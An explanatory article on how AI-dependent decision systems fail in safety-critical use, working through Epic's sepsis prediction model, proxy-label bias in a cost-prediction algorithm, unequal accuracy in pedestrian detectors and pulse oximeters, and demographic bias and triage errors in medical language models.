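# How AI decision systems fail in safety-critical use: biased models, deployment errors and departures from intent

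## What an AI-dependent decision system is and where it can fail

An AI-dependent decision system is one in which an AI model's output shapes a decision. It includes the data, software, people and machinery involved as well as the model. Hospitals, carmakers, armed forces and emergency services all run such systems. Many of these uses are safety-critical, meaning a wrong decision can cause death, injury or serious physical damage. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the US National Academies, gives nuclear reactors, cars and aeroplanes as the standard examples. It treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often harm happens with how bad it is, and a system counts as safe once its risk falls below what society will tolerate in that setting.

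The model, the part that engineers train on data, is only one part of an AI-dependent decision system. The system can hurt people even when the model is accurate, and it may do little damage with a poor model if someone later in the process checks the output. This is easiest to see by following one decision from beginning to end.

### From the patient to the treatment

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Many American hospitals therefore use software to monitor patients for it, often a model from Epic Systems, which also makes these hospitals' electronic health record. According to Epic's August 2025 count, cited in *Multicenter Prospective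 Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running version 2 of the model, and more than 100 organisations were still on version 1.

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with an infected wound. What matters is the state of his body, which nobody can observe directly. A nurse measures his temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and a laboratory counts his blood cells. The results go into his electronic record next to his age, diagnoses and drugs. Every 15 minutes, software pulls values from the record and feeds them to the model, which returns a score between 0 and 100. More software compares the score with a threshold that the hospital has picked, and puts an alert on a screen if the score is high enough. A doctor reads the alert, examines the man or doesn't, orders antibiotics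 or doesn't. Then he recovers, or he doesn't. (In an automated car there may be no doctor at this point in the chain: the output goes straight to the brakes.)

Each of these steps can fail while all the others work. Measurement, for example, can fail when a patient has no blood count yet. Epic advises hospitals to disregard such a patient's scores from the first hour because they vary too much. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that period, so those patients had no reliable score before the condition set in.

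Stored data can also introduce errors. Dutta and colleagues, who tested the model at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, had to match each of the model's inputs to its equivalent in the local records. Where the record had no entry for oxygen delivery, they filled in "room air". This is a sensible guess, but it will be wrong for any patient on oxygen whose nurse was too busy to record it.

The alert threshold can also be wrong for a particular hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the same model, the University of Michigan would have needed to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

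The evidence is thinnest for the last link, from alert to survival. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model. In that before-and-after comparison, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower with the model. They give the study little weight because it used billing codes to identify patients and may have included milder cases once staff were paying attention to sepsis.

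The designer and the operator share responsibility for the system. The designer specifies and builds it, and the operator is the organisation or person that runs it and relies on it. Here Epic is the designer and the hospital is the operator, but their roles can overlap. At Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the model's architecture and list of inputs, while the hospital's team matched the inputs and trained the model on about 250,000 local patient encounters.

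### Faults, failures and hazards

Engineers have a vocabulary for how things break. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out a widely applicable version of it in 2004. A fault is the cause of the trouble. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure happens when the error reaches the user, so that the service the user gets is no longer the correct one. (Outside this scheme "error" usually just means a wrong output.)

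Suppose someone at the hospital has matched the blood count to the wrong field. This is the fault, and it stays dormant until a patient has the test. The model then receives a false value, which is the error. If the score still falls on the correct side of the threshold, the error has no effect and nobody notices it. If the score drops from 40 to 12 and the alert never appears, the system has failed.

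This would be a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that looks normal and raises no error message. Most patients trigger no alert most of the time, so the nurse would see nothing unusual when an alert is missing. The engineering literature may use the term differently. Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" only for a system that delivers no output at all.

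A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a septic patient with a score of 12 is in a hazardous situation if the ward's staff wait for the alert, even though he has not yet been harmed. If a nurse spots the sepsis in time, the hospital may never learn that its software failed.

### A score and a page of text

Developers train a predictive model such as Epic's on past cases, each labeled sepsis or no sepsis. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the gap between its outputs and the labels. The trained model then returns one number for each new patient.

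A generative model produces text, images or code. Developers first train a text model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from everything that comes before. To write a summary of a hospital visit, the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the summary is complete. Mistakes in text generated this way are harder to count than mistakes in sepsis scores, which a hospital can compare with patients' outcomes. A visit summary might contain forty statements, of which thirty-nine are right and one lists a drug that the patient never took, and the hospital can't find that error by applying a threshold or checking a single outcome.

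One system can also combine the two types. Dutta and colleagues mention newer sepsis models that use large language models to extract signs such as confusion from doctors' notes. If the language model misses the word "confused", the risk score will be wrong even if it is calculated correctly.

Neither type will ever be free of error. According to the National Academies study, a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while safety engineers expect some critical subsystems to fail less than once in a billion. The study describes that gap as essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, so the rest of the system has to handle the mistakes.

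### What a good-looking alert does on a ward

The number of mistakes to handle depends on more than the model. If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the prevalence, or share who have the condition, is 7%. The alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it correctly leaves 90% of the patients without sepsis unflagged.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
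|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 93 | 837 | 930 |
| Total | 149 | 851 | 1,000 |

The system catches 56 patients and misses 14. It also raises 93 false alarms, because 10% of a large group is a lot of people. Of the 149 patients with an alert, only 56 have sepsis. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and here it is about 38%. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

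Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The alert is right for 893 of the 1,000 patients (89%), but a broken alert that never fired would be right for 930 (93%).

At a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, the same alert catches 16 of the 20 cases among 1,000 patients and raises 98 false alarms. Its PPV falls to 14%, even though the model hasn't changed. The four-site study includes a real example. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the alert wrongly flagged about 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. MetroHealth still had the lower PPV, 20% against 26%, because only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% at Oregon.

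Real alerts do worse than the worked example. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports a silent test of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. With each hospitalisation counted once, sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6% and PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When every score was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor on shift experiences, there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

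The measured prevalence of sepsis also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found prevalences of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%. Prevalence can also change over the years at a single hospital. This is one form of drift, a change in inputs or outcomes that alters a model's accuracy after deployment.

Calibration is a separate property from how well a model chooses which patients to flag. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 38% of the patients to whom it assigns a 38% risk have the condition. In the worked example, a screen that showed "80% risk" beside each of the 149 flagged patients would be badly calibrated, since only 56 of them are ill. A screen that showed 38% for the flagged patients and 1.6% for the rest (14 out of 851) would be well calibrated, although it would flag the same people. At the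 hospital with 2% prevalence, 38% would be too high, because only 14% of flagged patients there are ill.

This matters for Epic's score, which is out of 100 and is easy to mistake for a percentage. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and at every threshold, half or fewer of the flagged patients had sepsis.

If the hospital accepted a system with 80% sensitivity, the 14 missed patients are within specification. Someone investigating the death of one of these patients can't tell from that case alone whether it was an expected miss or the first caused by a fault, and needs other evidence to decide.

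### Three families of failure

Some systems have an acceptable overall error rate but make mistakes disproportionately in certain groups of people or kinds of case. This is bias in the statistical sense, meaning systematic rather than random error. In the Boston data, overall sensitivity was 62%, but it ranged from 35% in patients under 34 to 67% in those over 69. The figure for the youngest patients is based on only 54 cases, so it could be quite inaccurate. A hospital would see such differences only if it broke the results down instead of looking at the average alone.

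Other failures come from the deployment pipeline, which is everything between the trained model and the user. In these cases the model is sound, but the software around it corrupts its input or output. The mismatched blood count is an example, because the score is correct once somebody enters the right value by hand. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists eleven layers in which an AI system can fail, from the hardware at the bottom to the reasoning of AI agents at the top, and stresses that problems in one layer spread to others.

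A system can also lose accuracy between the model's scores and the alerts staff receive. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute for a sepsis model, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They suggest the likely cause is that an early false alarm silences the alerts that would have come when sepsis was really starting. The initial 0.62 was already weak, and they used a version of the model without local training. At sites that had tuned the model to their own patients, Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged individual scores over the next four hours. The exact drop may therefore not carry over to other hospitals, but the mechanism could.

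In the remaining family of failures, every component works as built, but the system still doesn't do what people wanted. The intent gap is the difference between what designers or operators meant and what the system does in use. Version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its predictors of sepsis. This is reasonable for prediction, since patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but it is close to useless as an early warning, because a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection. Dutta and colleagues report an earlier evaluation in which version 1's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, once the evaluators counted only scores from before treatment began. The antibiotics input may not explain all of that drop, but debugging would not have found the problem, because the software had no bug. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of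 failure includes cases where a system meets its specification but the specification is inadequate. Carmakers have a standard for a related problem, ISO 21448, which covers risks that arise when a vehicle's systems operate as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities.

A single accident can involve a biased model, a deployment error and a departure from intent. For example, a 26-year-old woman with sepsis might belong to an age group in which the model misses more cases. Her blood count goes into the wrong field, which lowers her score further. The ward's staff have come to read "no alert" as "no sepsis", a use the designer never intended. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures often prove, on later examination, to have several coexisting faults.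 Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that the most consequential failures of current AI systems look plausible, spread across components and weaken the very checks that should catch them. Their perspective piece has no new data, so it can't establish how common such failures are, but it describes the woman's case well. An investigator who fixed only the mismatched field would leave the other two causes in place for the next patient.

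## Models trained to predict the wrong quantity

Hospitals don't directly record how ill a patient is or how much care he needs. Developers therefore train models to predict something hospitals do record, such as bills, diagnoses, test results or prescriptions, and hope it tracks the quantity they care about. This recorded substitute is called a proxy label. Most medical labels are proxies to some degree, and many do little harm. Problems arise when the relationship between the proxy and the true quantity differs between groups of people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias, and it can affect even a model that predicts the proxy perfectly.

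### Why a perfect prediction can be biased

Call a patient's true need N, the recorded label Y, and everything the model sees in the patient's record X. If developers train the model to minimise its average squared error, then with enough data its score approaches

s(X) = E[Y | X]

which is the average label among patients whose records look the same. For a yes-or-no label, the same expression gives the probability that the label will be yes. N appears nowhere in it, so the score reflects need only as far as the label does.

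Suppose the label Y is proportional to need N, but at a different rate in each group, so that Y = k_A × N in group A and Y = k_B × N in group B. A model that predicts Y exactly will give the same score s to a patient in group A whose need is s/k_A and a patient in group B whose need is s/k_B. If k_B is smaller than k_A, patients in group B have to be sicker to get the same score.

In a hypothetical example, the label is a patient's medical costs next year, and the patient's need is measured by their number of chronic conditions. Each condition costs $2,000 a year in group A and $1,500 in group B, because people in group B find it harder to see a doctor. A program offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of $10,000 or more.

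| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, group A | Predicted cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 7 | $14,000 | $10,500 |
| 8 | $16,000 | $12,000 |

If each group has 100 patients in every row, the program takes 400 people from group A and 200 from group B. If the developers had trained the model to predict the number of conditions and set the cutoff at six, the program would still have taken 600 people, but 300 from each group. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would pass the cost model, because it predicted costs without error.

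Predicting costs more accurately can make this bias worse. A model given only the number of conditions would predict $1,750 per condition for everybody, which is wrong about costs in both groups but ranks patients correctly by need. Adding last year's spending improves the cost predictions but brings the bias back, because past spending reflects how much care people get as well as how ill they are. For the same reason, removing group membership from the inputs achieves little if it can be inferred from the other inputs.

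### The algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial algorithm. American health systems used it, and others like it, to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted health care costs. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm predicted lower costs for them.

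According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients whose score was at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrollment in the program. For those between the 55th and 96th percentiles, the patient's doctor had input on enrollment.

The sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores. Black and White patients could still differ in need when spending on them was equal, because more of the money spent on Black patients went to things like emergency visits for diabetes complications. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share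 of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The remedy was to change what the model predicted. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from a US health policy foundation, reports that the bias fell significantly when the model took account of health status as well as spending. But a count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, because an illness enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the true gap may have been larger than 26%. The researchers also compared biomarkers, such as blood test results, which don't depend on a diagnosis but do require someone to order the test.

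### What Epic's sepsis model was predicting

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model also had a label problem. One of the researchers who tested it said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he called that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A billing code records that a hospital charged for treating sepsis. It applies to the whole stay, so it doesn't show when the sepsis began, which an early warning has to get right.

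*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, using a definition of sepsis that also drew on vital signs and organ function. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. The alert could have given doctors new information about only one in 38 flagged patients, the 183 of 6,971 who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

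An Epic spokesperson replied in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that the researchers had skipped the tuning the model needs before use and had set a low alert threshold better suited to a rapid response team. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying its customers could see the formula and the inputs.

The complaint about the threshold is weak, because Michigan alerted at a score of six, within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The complaint about tuning is fairer, since a model tuned to local patients might well have done better.

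Some of the gap may come from the label. Dutta and colleagues cite another evaluation in which version 1 reached an AUC of 0.83 against diagnosis codes, as one would expect of a model that had learned to predict codes. That evaluation took place elsewhere with different patients, so the comparison isn't clean. More generally, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled results for five Epic models, including ones for readmission and missed appointments, and found that they did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own figures.

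### How a model learns a doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The order enters the record within minutes, but the patient may not meet the formal criteria for sepsis until later. Culture orders therefore tend to appear shortly before sepsis in the training data, and an algorithm trained on that data will learn to use them as predictors.

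In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 100 patients, 40 of whom have it. A model that only checks for a culture order, and so only reproduces the doctors' suspicions, would catch 80% of the sepsis cases and have an AUC of 0.87, which looks excellent. But before doctors order any cultures, it would give every patient the same score and its AUC would be 0.5.

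The below-chance result for version 1 that Dutta and colleagues cite comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which tested for this problem using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The study evaluated the model three times, each time using less of the patient's stay. The third evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

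| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A PPV of 5% is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random, since 4.9% of these hospitalisations involved sepsis. The middle row shows the usual test of such a model, which stops before sepsis officially begins. Stopping there doesn't make the test fair, because in 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had ordered a test or treatment before that point.

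The antibiotics input can't be the whole explanation. The AUC was 0.55 for scores from before the first antibiotic or fluid order, and 0.49 for scores from before the first culture or lactate order. Test orders seem to reveal at least as much about the doctor's suspicion as prescriptions do, though they also tend to come earlier, when prediction is harder.

Any model would have had less data to work with before treatment, because the typical septic patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the sepsis criteria were met. To separate this effect from reliance on doctors' behavior, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no doctors' orders in it. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so it too was hardly better than chance. Version 1's AUC fell further, which suggests that it relied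 on doctors' behavior, but much of the drop probably came from the harder task.

An Epic spokesperson responded to this study too, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, citing the before-and-after mortality result that Dutta and colleagues distrust and published work in which patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes earlier with the model. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite another evaluation that found no improvement in antibiotic timing. Even if Epic is right about the 40 minutes, this doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because an alert can prompt a doctor who already suspects sepsis to treat it sooner. Such a reminder may be useful, but Epic was selling the model as an early warning of sepsis.

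### The revised model

For version 2, released in 2022, Epic changed the type of model, let hospitals train it on their own patients and replaced the label with Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that researchers often use. As Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens by a set amount around the time of a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected when a doctor ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. This label is much closer to the illness than a billing code, but it depends partly on whether a doctor suspected an infection.

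The results are still better. Across their four health systems, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 before the criteria were met, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Where the model correctly flagged a patient, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order, depending on the site. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time the study's results were in line with the developer's.

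Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They timed Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotic order, so their main analysis already excluded most of what a cutoff at those orders would remove. It is unsurprising that the AUC didn't change. The lactate test was a more informative cutoff, and there the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop is hard to interpret because a separate measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the cutoff may have changed the mix of patients as well as the scores.

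Another reason for caution is that Wong and colleagues' comparison with doctors counts each hospital stay once. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated an untuned version 2 that way, they got an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.62 when they counted every score. They argue that counting each stay once overstates a model's performance, because the evaluator uses hindsight to pick which score represents each patient. Version 2 probably detects some sepsis before doctors act on it, which version 1 did not do at Michigan. It is less clear how often it does so at the moment a doctor is looking at the screen.

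The new label may also be timed too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the typical alert came 3.4 hours before onset at the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms. If the survey is a good guide, many of those alerts would arrive after a doctor should have started treatment. However, the survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians may spot sepsis sooner in a written account than on a busy ward.

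### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A patient who has sepsis but never gets a culture or antibiotics doesn't have sepsis under this label. Wong and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. It's an example of selective labels, where the record shows an outcome only for people whom somebody chose to test or treat. If the data treat everyone else as healthy, and the test itself is accurate, the model learns a product:

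P(recorded sepsis | X) = P(sepsis | X) × P(tested | sepsis, X)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each contain 50 people with sepsis. Doctors test 45 of the 50 in one group and 30 of the 50 in the other. A well-trained model will estimate the average risk at 4.5% in the first group and 3% in the second, though the true risk is 5% in both.

Evaluation won't reveal this, because the evaluators use the same records. The model looks perfectly calibrated in both groups. If a better model flagged the 20 patients in the second group whom doctors had missed, each of those alerts would count as a false alarm. The better model would get a lower score for finding the patients an early warning is meant to find.

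Developers sometimes leave untested people out of the data instead of counting them as healthy. The model then learns the risk among people doctors chose to test, but hospitals apply it to everyone.

The bias checklist mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. These have little to do with strokes but are common in people who use a lot of health care. The checklist attributes the result to the model's design. Selective labels could also contribute, since people who often see doctors are more likely to have a minor stroke diagnosed.

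Wong and colleagues checked version 2 for fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they'd expect from each group's sepsis rate. That's reassuring about errors in predicting the label, but an audit against that label can't show whether the label itself misses more sepsis in one group than in another.

Even within one hospital, recorded sepsis rates by race can differ between datasets. In Kamran and colleagues' Michigan data, sepsis appears in 6.2% of Black patients' hospitalisations and 4.7% of White patients'. In Wong and colleagues' data from the same hospital a few years later, the rate is lower for Black patients (2.8%) than for White patients (4.5%). The later study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency visits, and either change could explain the reversal. An auditor with only one of these datasets would have no reason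 to doubt its rates.

### How to detect a proxy

The way to catch a proxy is to check the score against something other than its own label. The checklist's question for developers is whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". In the earlier symbols, a score s treats groups A and B alike if

E[N | s, A] = E[N | s, B]

or in words, if patients with the same score have the same average need whichever group they belong to. Nobody can observe N, so an auditor sorts patients into bands by score and compares the groups within each band on several stand-ins for need. This is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap in chronic illness. A comparison of predicted and actual costs would not have found it.

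Checking for this problem requires several measures of health because each one misses some people. A count of diagnoses misses people who rarely see a doctor, and a blood test misses people who never had the test. If both show that one group is sicker at the same score, the label is probably the cause. If they disagree, one of the measures may be wrong.

The measures also need to be independent of each other and of the label. Dutta and colleagues compared the same version 2 scores with three definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. Two of the definitions time the onset of sepsis by cultures or antibiotics, which doctors order, so they share a weakness and agreement between them would prove little. The highest AUC was for the definition used in US hospital quality reporting, which times onset by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. This is mildly encouraging because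 it suggests the score follows more than doctors' orders.

Physicians can also review a sample of charts by hand, which Wong and colleagues describe as the standard for identifying sepsis, but charts don't include results for tests that nobody ran. A hospital could address this by testing a random sample of patients, regardless of what their doctors suspect. Deaths in hospital are an easier check because hospitals record them whether or not anyone suspected sepsis, but they also depend on the treatment patients received.

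## Unequal accuracy across groups of people and kinds of case

Even with the right label, a model can be far more accurate for some people than for others. The developers may have had too few examples of a group, an instrument may have measured that group badly, or the model may have learned a shortcut that works only in its training data. The fix depends on the cause. If an instrument reads too high, for example, collecting more data with it won't correct the error.

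### Too few examples

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a rare group has little influence on the result. If group B makes up a share q of the data, the overall error is

E = (1 − q) × E_A + q × E_B

If group B makes up 3% of cases, halving its error rate from 40% to 20% lowers the overall error rate by 0.6 percentage points. Cutting group A's error rate by 0.62 percentage points lowers the overall rate by about the same amount.

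In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of images taken from vehicles. Two people labeled the clearly visible pedestrians as children or adults. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults, and all eight did worse on children. The average gaps by gender and skin tone were small (1.2 and 0.4 percentage points), although at night most of the detectors missed significantly more women than men.

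Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. The miss rate for the whole group was therefore about 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults, and a developer who looked only at that figure would see little sign that children were missed more often. The detectors that were best overall also had the most unequal miss rates. Cascade RCNN missed 27% of children and 5% of adults, a ratio of about five to one, while PRNet missed 61% of children and 45% of adults.

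Scarcity may not have caused the gap. The count of 591 describes the test images, not the training data, and Li and colleagues suspect the cause is that children take up fewer pixels. If they're right, a sharper camera would help more than adding photographs of children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found clearly worse performance on children, so the problem isn't limited to these eight detectors.

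Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested whether eight detection methods performed differently depending on pose and which joints were hidden. It cites the finding about children but doesn't retest it. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians and notes that traditional datasets lack age labels and often fail to represent this group. Testing a detector on children may therefore require labeling the images by age first, as Li's team did.

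These results come from research models tested on single images, so they don't show how likely a car is to miss a child. A car gets many images of the same child and may also have radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

### Instruments that measure some people worse

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can make the estimate less accurate.

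*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known measurement of the problem. It compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood taken at almost the same time. At the University of Michigan, when the oximeter showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood test showed a true value below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. The researchers had records of race but no measurements of skin colour, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of pigment.

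Suppose an oximeter reads three points too high for patients with dark skin, and a hospital's software raises an alert at any reading under 92%. The alert goes off for patients with light skin when their oxygen falls below 92%, but for patients with dark skin only when it falls below 89%. A model that takes the reading as an input has the same problem, and a larger training set won't solve it if every new reading comes from the same kind of device. Developers could in principle correct for skin tone, but hospital records rarely include it, so a more accurate oximeter is the better fix.

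In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance proposing that manufacturers test each device on at least 150 people across a range of skin tones. The agency's 2013 guidance had asked for as few as ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. But stricter tests of new devices won't correct the readings already in hospital records, which developers will keep using as training data.

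### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018).

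A model trained on that mixture can do well by working out which hospital an image came from. The researchers found that a neural network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The pneumonia model reached 0.93 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.82 on images from a third, Indiana University. The hospital cue may not have caused this drop, since the third set of images differed in other ways too.

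A shortcut can also produce unequal accuracy within one hospital. If the sickest patients get their X-rays in bed from a portable machine, a model may learn to associate portable images with disease. It will then be least accurate for patients who don't fit this pattern, such as someone with early pneumonia who walked to the radiology department. Average accuracy will still look fine as long as such patients are rare.

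More recent chest X-ray models still have unequal error rates. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on both images and text missed disease more often in marginalised groups than radiologists did, and even more often in Black women. This finding doesn't establish that a shortcut caused the disparity.

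### The same illness with a different description

An auditor can test language models for bias more directly, by changing a few words about the patient and leaving the medical facts alone. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, used this method. The version published in Nature Medicine in April 2025 tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and each came in 32 variations that changed only details such as race, income, housing or gender identity, as AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* describes.

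The models' recommendations changed with the labels. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and often suggested basic tests or none for patients with low or middle incomes.

Because the illness was the same in every variation, differences in health can't explain these results. Some changes may still be defensible, such as keeping a homeless patient in hospital longer because he has nowhere to recover. It's harder to think of a medical reason why income should decide who gets a scan. The experiment also can't show how often real patients would be affected, since a doctor would normally see the recommendation first and might ignore it.

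### ChatGPT Health and the question of severity

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance to the public. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well it judged medical urgency, as described in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Their design can separate the effects of severity, demographics and other people's remarks.

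They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. That made 60 vignettes, or short written cases. They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, covering every combination of:

- a Black patient or a patient of unstated race (counted as White)
- a man or a woman
- with or without a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms
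- with or without an obstacle to getting care

This gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had set the correct answers in advance. Half of the vignettes had one correct letter, and the other half were borderline cases for which two neighbouring letters were acceptable. The results for the clear cases were:

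| Correct answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency and badly on the mildest and most urgent ones. Most of its overestimates of urgency in mild cases came from vignettes without objective data. It got 95.3% of those wrong, compared with 34.4% when test results ruled out something worse. News reports have misstated this result. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrote that the chatbot sent none of the patients without an emergency to the emergency room. That can't be true of the patients in row C, because the only answer more urgent than C is D, the emergency room.

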